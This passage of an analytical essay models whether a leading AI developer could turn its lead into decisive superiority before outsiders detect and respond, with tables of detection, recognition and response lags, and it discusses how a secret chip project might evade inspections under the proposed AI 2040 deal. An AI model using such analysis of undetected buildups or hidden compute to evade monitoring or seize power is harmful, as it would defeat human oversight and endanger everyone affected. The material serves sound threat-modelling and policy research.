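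They also disagreed about companies such as ASML, whose machines print advanced chips. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson doubted that the leader could steal the data, because such companies keep important information on offline machines and in their employees' heads. He thought going around ASML would take many months.

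How much of a lead survives depends heavily on whether AI stops improving rapidly before industry has grown much. If it does, Davidson expects other countries to get AI nearly as good as the leader's with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expects the two processes to overlap, so that the leader has more than half of the world's useful production before anyone catches up. He has only modest confidence in the details, and called the account of industrial growth in *AI 2027* an "extremely unconfident best guess". He also conceded that his example of Israel fails if the United States has more than ten times Israel's computing power, because the United States would then catch up quickly.

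Suppose the leader's industry starts to grow exponentially six and a half months before its rival's, from the same size and at the same rate. If industry doubles every year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for full automation, the leader's industry will stay about 1.5 times as large as its rival's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's will be 4.5 times as large, and if it doubles every month, about 90 times. A lead as long as today's would therefore become overwhelming industrial superiority only if factories doubled several times faster than most estimates suggest, or if the leader used its head start to stop its rival from growing. Davidson considered lasting sabotage of rivals the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side.

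### The margin in three cases

The margin is the build time minus the outsiders' total delay, so it combines the first four premises in one number. A route that needs little industry can test the fifth premise. The table gives a central figure for each delay in months, with the range in brackets.

| | Five-year buildup | One-year buildup | Eight-week small-footprint route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time | 60 | 12 | 2 |
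| Detection lag | 15 (5 to 28) | 3 (1 to 6) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2) |
| Recognition lag | 12 (4 to 24) | 12 (4 to 24) | 0.5 (0.2 to 1) |
| Decision and action | 15 (6 to 33) | 15 (6 to 33) | 2.3 (0.4 to 11) |
| **Margin** | **18 (−25 to 45)** | **−18 (−51 to 1)** | **−2.3 (−12 to 0.9)** |

For the five-year buildup, the detection lags come from the two Chinese silo fields and the median of the ten nuclear projects. The recognition lags are roughly those of Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, Israel before the Hamas attack and the United States over the Dimona reactor. The response lags are 6 months, from Israel's response to the Syrian reactor; 15 months, from the earlier worked example; and 33 months, from Europe's supply of shells to Ukraine. The one-year case uses the same recognition and response lags but divides the detection lags by five, because the buildup is five times as fast.

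The last column draws on emergencies instead, because people believe in an attack more readily once it has begun. Its response times come from the Cuban missile crisis, Britain's first Covid lockdown and the first Covid vaccines, and its other delays are guesses.

In a five-year buildup, outsiders have a year and a half to spare and would fail only if several things went wrong together. In a one-year buildup, they succeed only if every delay is at its shortest, and then with a month to spare. If the leader takes the small-footprint route, they have time to spare only if governments respond about as quickly as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

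The ends of each range assume that every delay is short or that every delay is long, which is unlikely. Changing one delay at a time is more informative, so each cell gives the margin with that delay at its shortest and at its longest, while the others stay at their central values.

| Delay that changes | Five-year buildup | One-year buildup | Eight-week route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 28 to 5 | −16 to −21 | −1.3 to −2.8 |
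| Recognition lag | 26 to 6 | −10 to −30 | −2.0 to −2.8 |
| Decision and action | 27 to 0 | −9 to −36 | −0.4 to −11 |

Build time has the largest effect, since cutting it from five years to one turns an 18-month margin into an 18-month shortfall. Of the delays that outsiders control, the response matters most in the one-year and eight-week cases and, narrowly, in the five-year one. Better detection helps a great deal against a slow buildup but hardly at all against a fast one. Even if outsiders learned of the one-year buildup on its first day, they would still finish responding 15 months late. To break even with a detection lag of three months, they would have to believe the evidence, decide and act within nine months. They could do that if they took only three months to be convinced and responded as fast as Israel did in 2007, but a response that fast has to be prepared beforehand.

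In the five-year case, rivals catch up in AI even if they don't notice the buildup. If today's gap stayed the same size, they would reach the leader's starting level after six and a half months, and could start building their own factories for purely commercial reasons. The leader would then have only a modest head start in industry by the time it finished its buildup. In the eight-week case, the attack is over long before rivals reach the leader's starting level.

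### Whether a faster buildup is easier to see

The one-year column favors the outsiders because it assumes that the whole detection lag shrinks as fast as the build time, when only part of it would. In the earlier 14-month example, building five times faster would cut the builder's five months to one, but satellites and analysts would still take nine. The lag would fall only to ten months, and the margin in the one-year case would be −25 instead of −18. If AI did the analysts' part in a week, the lag would be about four months.

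If the industry grows by doubling, having to build a much larger one gives outsiders only modestly more time to respond. Suppose a builder starts with one factory, outsiders notice the buildup at 100 and the industry becomes decisive at 10,000. It takes between six and seven doublings to reach 100 and as many again to reach 10,000, so outsiders notice halfway through, however fast the industry grows. If it doubles every year, they have about six and a half years left, and if it doubles every month, they have about six and a half months. If the industry had to reach 100,000 factories, they would have about three more doublings to respond, but they would not notice the buildup any sooner.

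Outsiders found the Hami silo field in a third of the time they took to find the one at Yumen, because by then they knew what to look for. But if an AI leader needs to succeed only once, outsiders may never see a second buildup where they could use what they learned from the first.

### A secret project in a monitored world

The AI Futures Project has modelled a related problem, in which the builder hides computers instead of factories and the rest of the world is already watching. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a plan, though they do not predict that it will happen. Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, to make all AI research public and to delay superintelligence until 2040. The obvious way to cheat is to keep some chips back for a secret project.

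Inspectors would start by finding the chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would help trace the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that 98.5 percent of existing chips would be tracked down. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan relies on about 99 percent of AI computing power being in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

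A supplement to *AI 2040* estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it began a competent effort a year before the deal. The estimate, as quoted by a commenter on LessWrong, is given with 80 percent confidence. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch where China cheats by building under a hydroelectric dam, it has about 500,000, comparable to the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already moved into China by the end of 2025.

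The authors put the secret project's chance of winning at less than 10 percent, because it would have to stay hidden and make progress fast enough with very few chips. About half of the world's computing power would be going into AI research done openly, roughly 200 times as much as the secret project would have. The plan deliberately lets the number of chips grow while holding back new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to a secret project.

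This makes algorithms the weakest point. If the computing needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, a project with 200 times less computing than the open projects would take about five years to reach the level they had on the day of the deal. The plan is meant to last eleven years. It tries to slow algorithmic progress far below that rate, and one defender estimates that about 90 percent of such progress depends on large amounts of computing, which a secret project would lack. But a critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement argued that somebody would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes how a published breakthrough in continual learning, which lets a model keep learning while people use it, would greatly help any secret project. Another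 commenter replied that keeping such a discovery between the two governments would not solve the problem, because each could then run it without the other knowing.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection to the estimate. China might sign the deal and run a secret project even if it expected the project to fail, since the deal would slow American progress anyway. The project's chance of success would then be a poor guide to whether China would try. Davidson has objected to the growing stock of chips, which a country could quickly turn to AI research if the deal broke down.

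The group's members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan, and they list the subject as needing more research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are most worried about a deal that comes late. Their scenario begins about a year before AI can do the work of human programmers. If the deal came after that, a secret project could start with AI systems that already did most of the research, and its 500,000 chips would be far more useful.
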